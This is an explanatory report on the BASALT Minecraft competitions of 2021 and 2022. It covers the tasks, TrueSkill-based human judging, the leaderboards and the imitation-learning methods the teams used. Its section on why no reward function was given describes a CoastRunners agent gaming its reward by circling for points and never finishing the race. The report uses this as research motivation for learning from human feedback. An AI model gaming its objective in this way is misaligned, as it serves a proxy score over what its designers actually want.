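# Results of the 2021 and 2022 BASALT competitions in Minecraft, and how far the agents fell short of human players

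## The four tasks and the rules of the two competitions

BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) is a machine-learning competition that researchers from UC Berkeley, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and several other institutions ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It uses Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world of cubic blocks that they can dig up and build with. Teams submitted agents, programs that play the game by themselves, for four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen up a pair of farm animals, and build a house that suits the village around it. The teams received a one-paragraph description of each task in English, but no program to score the agents' attempts. To rank the agents, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one.

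### Why the organisers left out a reward function

Most work on game-playing agents relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and gradually comes to favour whatever raises a numerical score. Someone has to write the reward function, the program that computes this score. The agent learns to get a high score, which may not be what that person intended. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise points learned to circle forever, picking up power-ups. This raised its score considerably, but it never finished the race.

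Shah and colleagues argue that learning algorithms treat the reward function as the definition of good behaviour in every situation, including those its author never thought about. They suggest treating it instead as one piece of possibly flawed evidence about what the author wants, and collecting other evidence too, such as recordings of people doing the task or their judgments about which of two attempts is better. They call methods that do this "learning from human feedback".

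Researchers could already test such methods on existing games by hiding the score from the agent and checking it afterwards. But in many games, an agent can make progress without being taught the goal. In a lot of Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, still tend to score well. In Hopper, where a simulated robot has to hop along without falling, an agent that received the same reward whatever it did reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright already correlates with the score. In Minecraft, by contrast, people pursue all sorts of projects, and nothing in the game steers a player on a hillside towards making a waterfall, so an agent that makes one must somehow have got the idea from people.

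Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) add in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they built the tasks around high-level concepts that a program cannot easily identify. They wanted teams to be in the position of a designer who can describe a goal but cannot write it as a formula. They also set four tasks and ranked teams on all four together, hoping to discourage code that works for only one task, though they did not forbid it.

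### What the agents had to do

An episode is one attempt at a task in one Minecraft world, and the agent has to decide when to end it. In 2021 the agent ended an episode by throwing a snowball, which every agent carried for this purpose. In 2022 it pressed the Escape key. Otherwise the tasks stayed much the same, and the table below gives the 2022 version. The starting items come from the documentation of MineRL, the project whose software lets programs play Minecraft. The last column gives the average time people took on the same task when they recorded examples for the teams. These times come from *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the paper that describes the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset.

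| Task | Starting place | Starting items | Time limit | Average human episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | One water bucket, 20 cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Village | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, one carrot, one wheat, one wheat seeds | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
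| BuildVillageHouse | Village | Stone axe, stone pickaxe, 64 each of 28 materials | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

FindCave has the shortest instruction, which tells the agent to look around for a cave and end the episode once inside. The agent may not dig down from the surface to reach one. A person can usually tell a cave from a pit or an overhang at a glance, but it is not obvious what a program should measure to do the same. A score for being underground in the dark would reward an agent for digging itself a hole, which is presumably why the organisers' instruction forbids it.

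In MakeWaterfall the agent must build a "beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot with a good view of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the organisers treat whatever is on the screen when the agent ends the episode as its photograph. A program could check whether water is flowing from somewhere the agent poured it. It could not so easily check the beauty, and the people judging the videos had to consider both. (The 2021 proposal promised two buckets of water. MineRL's *General Information*, which documents the 2021 software, lists one, and one is enough for a large waterfall.)

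The requirements for CreateVillageAnimalPen are more like a checklist. The pen must stand next to one of the village houses, hold at least two animals of one kind and none of any other, and have a gate that players can use. The agent lures animals by holding food they like. It may kill a stray animal that wanders into the pen and reshape the ground around the house, but it must not harm the village. The organisers gave examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms and attacking villagers, but no list could cover every way of harming a village. A programmer with full access to the game's internal data could probably verify most of the other conditions. Under the rules described below, the teams had no such access and had to work from what was on the screen.

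BuildVillageHouse is the most demanding task. The agent must build a new house in the style of the village, in a sensible place such as beside the path, without damaging what is already there. It then gives a tour by turning slowly so that the walls and roof come into view. Village styles vary with the surrounding landscape, so the agent starts with a long list of materials. The organisers said they were more interested in slight deviations than in exact copies, so comparing the house with a blueprint would not be enough to judge it. In 2021 agents started with ready-made planks, doors and stairs, but in 2022 they started with logs and stone and had to craft any finished parts themselves.

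The organisers meant FindCave to be the easiest task and building a house to be the hardest, and the human times in the table fit that order. None of the tasks is hard for a person who knows the game. In the recordings that Milani and colleagues describe, players ended 95% of episodes themselves rather than dying or running out of time. They count these episodes as successes, which is generous in a few cases (one player apparently pressed Escape by mistake after two seconds), but they found such cases to be rare.

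### What the teams could learn from

Demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, were the most plentiful form of human input. Each recording has twenty screen images a second, each paired with the keyboard and mouse actions the player took at that moment. A team can use demonstrations to train a policy, the function that picks the agent's next action from what it has observed.

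The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The training program shows a neural network an image from a demonstration, has it predict what the demonstrator did next, and adjusts the network whenever the prediction is wrong. This procedure gives the network no information about the purpose of the task. In the organisers' own 2021 example, the agent cloned from waterfall-making demonstrations learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not make any. Shah and colleagues suspect that this is because pouring the water takes up a tiny fraction of each demonstration, and most of the rest is walking about in the hills. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, also noted on its 2021 page that the agent had no memory, so when it saw a waterfall it could hardly tell whether it had made it.

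A team could also try to replace the missing score with a reward model. This is a network that learns from human judgements, typically about which of two video clips shows the better behaviour, to score good clips higher than bad ones. Reinforcement learning can then use these scores in place of a reward function.

The theme of the competition became fine-tuning in 2022, which means taking a network that has already learned something general and training it further on data for a particular task. All teams received VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft from internet video.

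### Rules and resources

Shah and colleagues describe their approach to the rules as "no-holds-barred". Teams could use almost any method. The main restriction was that they could not extract information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the official interface gave them, either in training or in the final agent. For instance, a program that reads the simulator's data to check whether the agent is in a village would break the rule. The organisers reasoned that real-world applications rarely come with a perfect simulator to inspect. In 2022, AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* explicitly allowed teams to write hard-coded rules for moving the player or use computer vision to detect objects. So although the organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, a team could in principle win with very little of it. MineRL Diamond, a sister competition with an ordinary reward function, did restrict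 methods, to keep teams from building in their own knowledge of the game.

Teams submitted their trained agents and the code used to train them. For the leading entries, the organisers read the code and reran the training from scratch to check that it produced an agent of about the same quality. This retraining could take at most four days of computing in total for the four tasks. It could also use up to ten hours of live human feedback, such as labels or comparisons, which the team could divide among the tasks as it chose. Hired contractors gave this feedback over a remote connection after reading at most ten pages of instructions.

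| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations supplied | 40 to 80 per task | 778 to 5,466 episodes per task, 13,128 in all |
| Image resolution | 64 × 64 pixels | 640 × 360 pixels |
| Models supplied | Baseline policies only | VPT and baselines built on it |
| Baseline method | Behavioural cloning from scratch | Fine-tuning VPT by behavioural cloning |
| Retraining limit | Four days; 6 CPU cores, one K80 graphics card | Four days; 12 CPU cores, one K80 graphics card |
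| Online human feedback | Ten hours | Ten hours |
| Upload limit | No file over 30 MB | 30 MB for a team's own data and models |
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| Individuals | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |

The upload limit was meant to stop teams from hiding large datasets or finished models in their training code. In 2022, VPT and the official demonstrations did not count towards the 30 MB limit. Teams could add other pretrained models only if these fit within the limit, were public by July 1, 2022, and had not been trained on Minecraft data.

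The controls changed along with the image size. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* lists a new version of the simulator, with "human-level" observations and actions, among the year's major changes. In 2021 an agent could equip an item by naming it and received a count of what it was carrying, whereas in 2022 it had to open the inventory and move a mouse pointer, as a person does. The new controls made the second competition harder, but the teams also received far more demonstrations. For the house task, which had the fewest recordings, they received at least about ten times as many as the year before.

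Published figures for the total length of these demonstrations differ. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' retrospective on 2022, gives over 600 hours. *BEDD*, written by largely the same group, gives 361 hours and says that this is the dataset the competitors received. The smaller figure is better supported. The dataset contains 26 million pairs of image and action, which at twenty pairs a second makes 361 hours, and 13,128 episodes with an average length of 99 seconds give the same total. These checks are hardly independent, since all the numbers presumably come from one count. The budget is also hard to reconcile with 600 hours. The organisers set aside 10,000 dollars for contractors at 20 dollars an hour, enough for 500 hours at most, and the only other recordings came from three members of the organising team. Neither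 paper explains the larger figure, which may be an early estimate or may include unreleased footage.

The participation figures come from the 2022 retrospective, whereas Shah and colleagues had earlier put the number of people registered in 2021 at around 300. The near doubling of submissions overstates the growth in serious entries. Milani and colleagues think part of the rise came from an introductory track, added in 2022, with a rewarded task (obtain a diamond shovel). On the final leaderboards, seven teams in 2021 and eight in 2022 have a higher average than the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline. Milani and colleagues report that 10 and 11 teams beat the baselines, but those are the total numbers of teams listed, and three in each year average below the behavioural cloning baseline.

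## How human judgements were turned into scores

The organisers collected thousands of judgements about which of two agents did better and used them to estimate a rating for each agent on each task. They then combined each agent's four ratings into one score.

### One match

The organisers ran every agent in a fixed set of test worlds that the teams had not trained on, and recorded each attempt. Each match paired two videos of different agents attempting the same task from the same starting point in the same world. Using the same world removed some of the luck, since a cave may be near the starting point in one world but not in another.

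In 2022, the judge saw the two videos on a web page along with the task description. The page asked several specific questions, such as which player seemed more human-like, but the ranking used only the judge's answer to which player was better overall. The judge could answer left, right or draw, and had to explain the choice in writing. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues report 273 hours of judging for 3,049 comparisons, a little over five minutes each.

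A judge can pick a winner even when both agents fail. In one waterfall match, the judge noted that one player could not even climb the mountainside, while the other did not finish the task but at least seemed to know how to get around. This is a large part of why the organisers chose comparisons. Milani and colleagues point out that an agent that completes only part of a task is hard to grade on its own. But a winning record does not measure how often an agent succeeds, since an agent could in principle win most of its house-building matches without ever finishing a house.

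### From answers to ratings

The organisers turned the answers into ratings using TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed to match players of similar ability in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006), in *TrueSkill*, present it as a generalisation of the Elo system used in chess. Unlike Elo, which gives each player a single number, TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each rating is, and it models draws explicitly.

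A TrueSkill rating is a normal distribution (a bell curve) over an agent's possible skill. Its mean, m, is the best estimate of the skill, and its standard deviation, s, is the uncertainty. An agent does not do equally well every time, so the model treats its performance in a match as its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. If the two agents' performances differ by no more than a margin ε, the match is a draw. Otherwise, the agent with the higher performance wins.

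The probability of a win follows from this. Agent 1's performance has mean m₁ and variance s₁² + β², and agent 2's has mean m₂ and variance s₂² + β². The difference between them is therefore also normal, with mean m₁ − m₂ and variance 2β² + s₁² + s₂². Agent 1 wins if the difference is greater than ε, so

P(agent 1 beats agent 2) = Φ( (m₁ − m₂ − ε) / c ), where c = √(2β² + s₁² + s₂²)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

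After each answer, TrueSkill uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the agents' skills. The result is not exactly a bell curve, so the system replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance. If agent 1 wins, m₁ rises by (s₁²/c) × V and m₂ falls by (s₂²/c) × V, where t = (m₁ − m₂ − ε)/c and V is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by Φ(t). V is large when t is well below zero, which happens when the lower-rated agent wins. The factors s₁² and s₂² make uncertain ratings move more than settled ones. A draw pulls unequal ratings towards each other, but leaves both means unchanged if the agents already have the same mean and the same uncertainty.

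For Xbox Live, Microsoft's gaming service, Herbrich and colleagues start every player at m = 25 and s = 25/3, with β equal to half of that s. Suppose two new agents meet on these settings, and ignore the draw margin for simplicity. The winner moves up to about 29.2 and the loser down to about 20.8, while both uncertainties shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. The model now gives the winner a 76% chance in a rematch. Later answers have much less effect. Shah and colleagues report that uncertainties in 2021 ended up at around 0.7, and at that point a win between equals would move each rating by only about 0.07. (The organisers' retrospectives do not give their own settings, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not a reconstruction of an actual match.)

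### From four ratings to one score

Each team ended up with four ratings, one per task. To combine them, the organisers took the mean of each rating, x, and converted it into a normalised score:

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' x values on that task. This σ is the spread between agents, not the uncertainty of one agent's rating. A team's overall score is the average of its scores on the four tasks.

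Without the "max", this would be an ordinary z-score, which measures how many standard deviations an agent is above or below the average. Z-scores stop one task from dominating just because its ratings are more spread out. But if all the agents behave much the same on a task, σ is tiny, and dividing by it exaggerates meaningless differences. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1.

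This mattered a great deal in 2021. Shah and colleagues published the following leaderboard, in which the baseline is the organisers' behavioural cloning agent.

| Team, 2021 | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | -0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | -0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
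| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | -0.71 | -0.08 | 0.18 |
| yamato.kataoka | -0.10 | -0.17 | 0.00 | -0.24 | 0.00 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | -0.17 | -0.60 | 0.18 | -0.25 | -0.03 |
| UEF | -0.19 | -0.19 | -0.49 | -0.03 | -0.05 |
| Baseline | -0.21 | -0.26 | -0.43 | -0.04 | -0.12 |
| chrischongtt | -0.30 | -0.60 | -0.32 | -0.20 | -0.06 |
| Granite | -0.41 | 0.10 | -0.61 | -1.12 | 0.00 |
| PA-P | -0.49 | -0.36 | -0.76 | -0.79 | -0.05 |

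The house scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Dividing by that figure would have raised mina's score from 0.18 to about 2, nearly as high as KAIROS's waterfall score, although the judges could hardly tell the agents' attempts at a house apart. The standard deviation is also below 1 for FindCave (about 0.5) and the animal pen (about 0.7), so the limit applied to those tasks too. Only the waterfall scores have a standard deviation close to 1.

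The choice of formula decided who came first. With ordinary z-scores on all four tasks, obsidian would have won with an average of about 1.3, and KAIROS would have come fourth with about 0.5. Without the house task, where the limit is easiest to justify, obsidian would still have come first on z-scores, and KAIROS would have come third. These results don't make the organisers' formula wrong. It lets a big lead count for more than a small one, which seems reasonable, and AIcrowd had told teams from the start that it would combine their scores on all four tasks.

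### How firm the 2021 ranking is

KAIROS won because of its score on MakeWaterfall. It was below average at finding caves and building houses, and only slightly above average with animals. If it had scored 0.21 on MakeWaterfall, as obsidian did, its average would have been about 0.02, other things equal, and it would have finished fourth.

The top three teams' scores are close together, at 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Each rating has a typical uncertainty of 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the average of four ratings has an uncertainty of about 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of about 0.5. The gap between KAIROS in first place and NotYourRL in third is 0.12, so as a rough estimate, there is only about a 60% chance that KAIROS was really better by the competition's own measure.

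The figure of 0.7 may overstate the uncertainty. On the house task, all eleven ratings were within 0.3 of each other, which would be very unlikely if each had a random error of 0.7. But halving the uncertainty would still leave NotYourRL with about one chance in three of being the better team. Shah and colleagues also think a second evaluation could plausibly have ranked the top three in a different order. They are more confident about the divide between these three and the other teams. The gap between NotYourRL and mina is 0.50, about as large as the rough uncertainty of the difference, so the divide is probably real, but the ratings alone do not prove it.

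### Who judged, and how often they called a draw

The 2021 judging had two phases. In the first, visitors to the competition website and participants compared videos, with a 500-dollar lottery as an incentive. Their comparisons determined the public leaderboard and which agents advanced to the second phase. Paid contractors with no stake in the competition then made the comparisons for the final ranking, partly to prevent sabotage. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for providing the comparisons. The final ranking was completely different from the public leaderboard. The organisers blame this on too few comparisons in the first phase. Teams had therefore been developing their agents with little reliable information about whether the agents were improving.

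Even the contractors often saw no difference. Milani and colleagues report that 80% of the answers in 2021 were draws, but the 2021 retrospective they cite for this number does not contain it. At that rate, only 200 of every 1,000 answers produce a winner, which helps explain why the organisers needed thousands of comparisons and still could not separate the leading teams.

In 2022, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and tested their basic knowledge of Minecraft. They read the judges' written explanations and threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers, none of whom contributed more than about a tenth of them.

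| Task, 2022 | Valid answers | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% |

The judges called more draws on the two village tasks, so the organisers collected extra answers for those tasks. Across all four tasks, 37% of the answers were draws, less than half the previous year's rate.

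Milani and colleagues caution that the change of judges may account for the difference in draw rates. They also report better performance, so the agents may have been easier to tell apart because some of them had become good. Workers who had to justify every answer, and knew that the organisers could reject it, might also have hesitated to click "draw".

The pool had also changed. In 2022 it contained 17 entries: the agents of 13 teams, the organisers' baseline, an agent that acted at random, and recordings of two expert players. The experts and the random agent are usually easy to tell from the rest. If all 17 had met equally often, a third of the matches would have involved at least one of these three. Even if none of those matches had ended in a draw, the draw rate among the remaining matches would have been about 56%, still well below 80%. So the new entries could explain part of the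 drop, but probably not all of it.

### The 2022 leaderboard

| Team, 2022 | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | -0.20 | -0.18 |
| JustATry | -0.15 | -0.31 | -0.02 | -0.15 | -0.14 |
| TheRealMiners | -0.16 | 0.07 | -0.03 | -0.28 | -0.38 |
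| yamato.kataoka | -0.25 | -0.33 | -0.20 | -0.27 | -0.18 |
| corianas | -0.25 | -0.05 | -0.26 | -0.45 | -0.24 |
| Li_and_Ivan | -0.31 | -0.15 | -0.72 | -0.14 | -0.22 |
| Baseline | -0.32 | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.19 | -0.42 |
| KAIROS | -0.36 | -0.35 | -0.32 | -0.41 | -0.36 |
| Miner007 | -0.37 | -0.07 | -0.76 | -0.12 | -0.52 |
| KABasalt | -0.38 | -0.57 | -0.23 | -0.41 | -0.31 |

GoUp was the clear winner this time. It came first on every task except FindCave, and its lead of 0.60 over UniTeam is larger than the gap between UniTeam and the last team in the table. The order further down is much less certain. For example, Li_and_Ivan is 0.01 ahead of the baseline.

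In the paper's text, Milani and colleagues give GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which does not match this table. GoUp's four scores in the table average 0.73, and their sum, which the appendix defines as the final score, would be 2.91. Like the miscount of teams above the baseline, this error does not affect the order of the teams.

Milani and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they included the two experts and the random agent when they calculated μ and σ. Including the experts, who averaged 2.43 and 2.17, would raise both μ and σ, making the teams' scores lower and closer together. Including the random agent, at -1.35, would also raise σ. Subtracting the mean makes the scores of everyone in the calculation add up to zero. In 2021, each column of the leaderboard adds up to zero, give or take 0.01 for rounding, which suggests that all three were included.

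The published table for 2022 omits two of the 13 teams, so its columns need not add up to exactly zero, but we can work out what the missing teams would have averaged. If the organisers left the experts and the random agent out of the calculation, the two teams would have averaged about 0.8, higher than the winner. If they included all 17 entries, the two teams would have averaged about -0.8, between the last team in the table and the random agent, which is where we would expect teams that did not make the table. With the experts and the random agent included, the published scores also have a standard deviation of 0.97 or 0.98 on every task, close to the 1 that the formula should produce. The organisers therefore almost certainly included the experts and the random agent.

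### Why the two years are not comparable

GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 and KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly. Shah and colleagues warn that scores calculated from comparisons are meaningful only relative to the group of agents compared. In 2021, an agent with a score of 0.67 was well above a field of ten teams and a baseline. The 2022 field included expert players, so the same skill would earn a lower score.

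KAIROS's score fell from 0.67 in 2021 to -0.36 in 2022, and the baseline's fell from -0.21 to -0.32. Neither drop is evidence of a worse agent, because KAIROS and the organisers had both changed methods, and their agents faced different opponents and judges and a harder set of controls. An agent judged in both years could have linked the two scales, at least roughly, but no agent appears on both leaderboards. The behavioural cloning baseline comes closest in name, but the 2021 version learned from scratch, whereas the 2022 version started from VPT.

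## Imitating demonstrations from scratch in 2021

The organisers gave the 2021 teams a baseline agent that they had trained by behavioural cloning. Shah and colleagues count only about five teams that did something other than modify or extend its code. The baseline averaged -0.21 on the final leaderboard and placed eighth out of eleven. Team obsidian came second with 0.61, and its agent, like the baseline, used no human input beyond the supplied demonstrations. A team could therefore score much higher than the baseline with demonstrations alone, though it is harder to say which of obsidian's changes improved its score.

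### How the organisers trained the baseline

For each task, the organisers trained a neural network on the full set of recordings. Its only input was a single image from the player's point of view. Training maximised the average of

log π(a | s)

over all the recorded pairs, where s is the image, a is the demonstrator's action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. This took a couple of hours.

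According to AIcrowd, every task except FindCave also gave the agent information besides the image, but the baseline ignored it so that the same code would run on all four tasks. The organisers' only change to the actions was to replace camera angles with discrete turns up, down, left and right. A key is either pressed or not, while an angle can take any value, so their log probabilities are on different scales. The organisers used discrete turns to make those scales more comparable.

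### Why cloning falls short on these tasks

The teams had only 40 to 80 recordings of human players per task. If those players were about as fast as the ones in 2022, who took a minute on average to find a cave, the FindCave recordings contained at most about 80 minutes of play. Minecraft generates a different landscape for every world, so the test worlds were bound to contain views unlike anything in the recordings.

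As Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues explain in *IQ-Learn* (2021), the paper behind obsidian's agent, small errors can quickly compound when a cloned agent leaves the situations that the demonstrators were in. Someone who knows the game rarely gets stuck facing a cliff, so the recordings would contain few examples of backing away from one. An agent that drifts off course and hits a cliff has to guess, and a bad guess takes it somewhere even less familiar. The agent picks an action twenty times a second. If each action carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake it could not recover from, the agent would have a 30% chance of getting through one minute and a 3% chance of lasting the three minutes that FindCave allows.

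The actions that decide a task are also very rare in the data. A demonstrator throws the snowball once, to end the episode. In a one-minute recording, that is one frame in 1,200, and a network that never predicts a throw is right about the other 1,199. Pouring water is similarly rare, which probably explains the baseline's trouble with making waterfalls. An agent can also end the episode too early. If it has learned how often people throw snowballs but not when, it will throw one with probability 1/1,200 at every step, and about 63% of the time it will end the episode within a minute, wherever it is.

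Doing nothing, on the other hand, is too common. People pause to look around or think, and a two-second pause adds forty examples of standing still. The baseline had no memory, so if it always chose the most likely action and that action was to do nothing, the picture would hardly change and it would do nothing again. If it picked actions at random according to their probabilities, it would eventually move, but it would waste time. The organisers don't report how much this hurt the baseline, but they say they trained it on the full dataset, which suggests they left the idle frames in.

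It is also hard to know when to stop training. Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) used the same method in an earlier Minecraft competition and found in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* that an agent's performance could vary significantly depending on when they stopped. In that competition, a score could show which version was best, but BASALT teams had to watch their agents play and judge for themselves. Shah and colleagues suspect that this difficulty was one reason fewer people took part in BASALT than in its sister competition.

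### How IQ-Learn gets a reward and a policy from one function

Obsidian's two members, Divyansh Garg and Edmund Mills, had only three weeks to prepare, according to *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They used IQ-Learn, an algorithm Garg had recently developed at Stanford. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrators' behaviour optimal and uses it to train a policy. This should help in unfamiliar situations, because a reward function can rank actions even where no demonstration shows what to do.

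Earlier methods often trained two networks against each other. Stanford AI Lab's *Learning to Imitate* describes a version in which one network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrators', and the agent earns reward when that network classifies its behaviour as theirs. Such training is unstable and needs careful tuning. IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training by learning a single function, Q.

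Q(s, a) estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (slightly below 1) per step. Given Q, the value of a situation is

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all possible actions a.

This is roughly the Q of the best action, plus a bonus when several actions are about equally good. (The sum needs a finite list of actions, so obsidian used discrete camera turns too.) The policy is then

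π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

which means that the agent takes actions with a higher Q more often. The reward for a single step from s to s′ is

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

because subtracting what the agent can expect from the next situation onwards leaves what it earned in this one.

For example, suppose an agent at the mouth of a cave can only walk in, with a Q of 2, or turn away, with a Q of 0. V is then log(e² + e⁰), or about 2.13, and the agent walks in with probability exp(2 − 2.13), about 88%. If γ is 0.99 and the situation just inside has a V of 1.5, the reward for walking in is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, about 0.5. Neither the reward nor the policy needs a separate network, because both can be computed from Q.

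To find Q, Garg and colleagues maximise

J(Q) = E_demo[ φ( Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ) ] − (1 − γ) E_start[ V(s₀) ]

where E_demo is an average over the demonstrated steps, E_start is an average over starting situations s₀, and V(s′) is itself an average if an action can have several outcomes. The expression inside φ is the reward for something a demonstrator did, so maximising J raises the rewards for demonstrated behaviour. V(s₀) is what the agent's own policy can expect to collect from the start, and subtracting it keeps J from favouring high rewards for everything else as well. The function φ stops the rewards from growing without limit. In their experiments on Atari games, Garg and colleagues use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α is a positive constant. This φ rises until x reaches 2α and then falls.

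### What the agent learns from its own play

Estimating V only at starting situations made the network overfit to them, so Garg and colleagues use an equivalent expression. If you add up V(s) − γV(s′) over all the steps of an episode, discounting by γ at each step, the later values cancel and only V(s₀) remains. An average of V(s) − γV(s′) over many steps can therefore replace the term that contains V(s₀).

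When all of these steps come from demonstrations, IQ-Learn turns out to be close to behavioural cloning. With the φ above, the two γV(s′) terms outside the square cancel, and the objective becomes

E_demo[ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] − (1/4α) E_demo[ (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))² ]

Q(s, a) − V(s) is log π(a | s), the quantity that behavioural cloning maximises, so this offline version is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on large rewards. The penalty links the Q of each action to the value of the state that follows, whereas plain cloning treats each frame separately.

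Obsidian used the online version, in which the agent also plays Minecraft during training. The program stores the agent's steps in a replay buffer. To estimate the average of V(s) − γV(s′), it takes half the steps from this buffer and half from the demonstrations, a mix that Garg and colleagues found to work best. For steps in the buffer, V(s) − γV(s′) is roughly the reward the agent earns by following its own policy. Training lowers this reward, while the φ term still raises the rewards for the demonstrators' actions.

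The agent's mistakes thus become part of its training data. If it wanders into a lake, the buffer will contain views of the lake, even if no demonstrator swam there. Because Q covers future rewards as well as the next one, an action that leads back to situations like those in the demonstrations can have a high Q even if no demonstrator had to take it. Behavioural cloning has no comparable way to learn how to recover from mistakes. No person has to watch or grade the agent's extra play, so the demonstrations remain the only human input.

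Garg and colleagues had good results on standard tests. With 20 demonstrations per game, their agent matched expert play in the Atari game Space Invaders and came close in Pong and Breakout. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, it matched the expert with one demonstration. But the BASALT organisers distrusted tests of this kind, and the Minecraft tasks were a harder test of whether the algorithm could learn a goal from people.

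### Memory and the practical adjustments

Obsidian's policy contained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one image to the next, so the agent's choices could depend on what had happened earlier. Shah and colleagues call the LSTM a crucial part of the approach and report that the agent learned more complex behaviour than similarly trained agents without one.

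Swimming, one of their examples, requires an agent to repeat the same action over many steps. An agent without memory chooses an action from an image of water twenty times a second, and may keep switching between actions. An LSTM can remember that the agent is already swimming.

In MakeWaterfall, the LSTM let the agent keep track of having poured the water, so it could stay nearby and then end the episode. Agents that moved away tended to fail because the judges then had no proper photograph of the waterfall. Longer training sequences helped particularly in this task because they let the LSTM connect events further apart. But obsidian's agent, unlike the baseline, also received its inventory as input, and an empty bucket is a good clue that the water has been poured. The organisers don't report how much of the improvement came from the LSTM and how much from the inventory input.

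Among several smaller changes, the team deleted all frames with no action from the demonstrations, so the agent had no examples of standing still to copy. They also shifted the training images sideways by random amounts while keeping the recorded action the same. This produces extra training examples and makes the network less dependent on where things appear on the screen, which is useful with so few demonstrations.

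The agent also tended to end episodes early. In the snowball example above, it ends most episodes within a minute because it has 1,200 chances to act on a tiny probability. The team therefore let the agent end an episode only when the probability it gave to doing so was above a threshold, so that it had to be fairly confident. KAIROS, the winning team, went further and scripted the ending in FindCave.

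Obsidian used the same approach for all four tasks, as the organisers had hoped teams would. Between tasks, the team changed only the lists of items and actions, a few settings such as the size of the network, and the training time. They added little domain knowledge compared with what KAIROS built in by hand. Stanford HAI writes that they added none, which is a slight exaggeration, since they had to know that idle frames are unhelpful and that ending an episode needs special treatment.

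### How well it worked

Obsidian had the best score of any team on FindCave, 1.07 against the baseline's -0.26. On the animal pen it scored 1.00 against -0.04, the second-best score after NotYourRL's. Its lead over the baseline was smaller on the waterfall (0.21 against -0.43) and smallest on the house (0.15 against -0.12). Given the rough uncertainties from the previous section, the 0.82 gap between their average scores implies about a 95% chance that obsidian's agent was really better than the baseline overall. For the house alone, the chance is only about 60%.

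These scores are relative to the other agents, so an agent could score well without usually completing the tasks. Shah and colleagues say that even the best agents found caves far less reliably than people do. Stanford AI Lab calls obsidian's agent adept at finding caves and making waterfalls, but says its pens often failed to enclose the animals. Stanford HAI adds that the agent once caged a villager instead of an animal and once accidentally stacked fences into a tower. It still scored 1.00 on the pen task because the other agents were mostly worse.

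The houses were messy and incomplete, and the agent often abandoned one to start another. A better memory than the agent's small LSTM could help, according to the blog post. An earlier result had looked much more promising. An entry by Mills has a score of 2.845 on AIcrowd's list of submissions for the house task. But the other figures in that row appear to include an uncertainty of about 2.6, nearly four times what was typical in the final ranking, and the entry may not be the one that the contractors judged.

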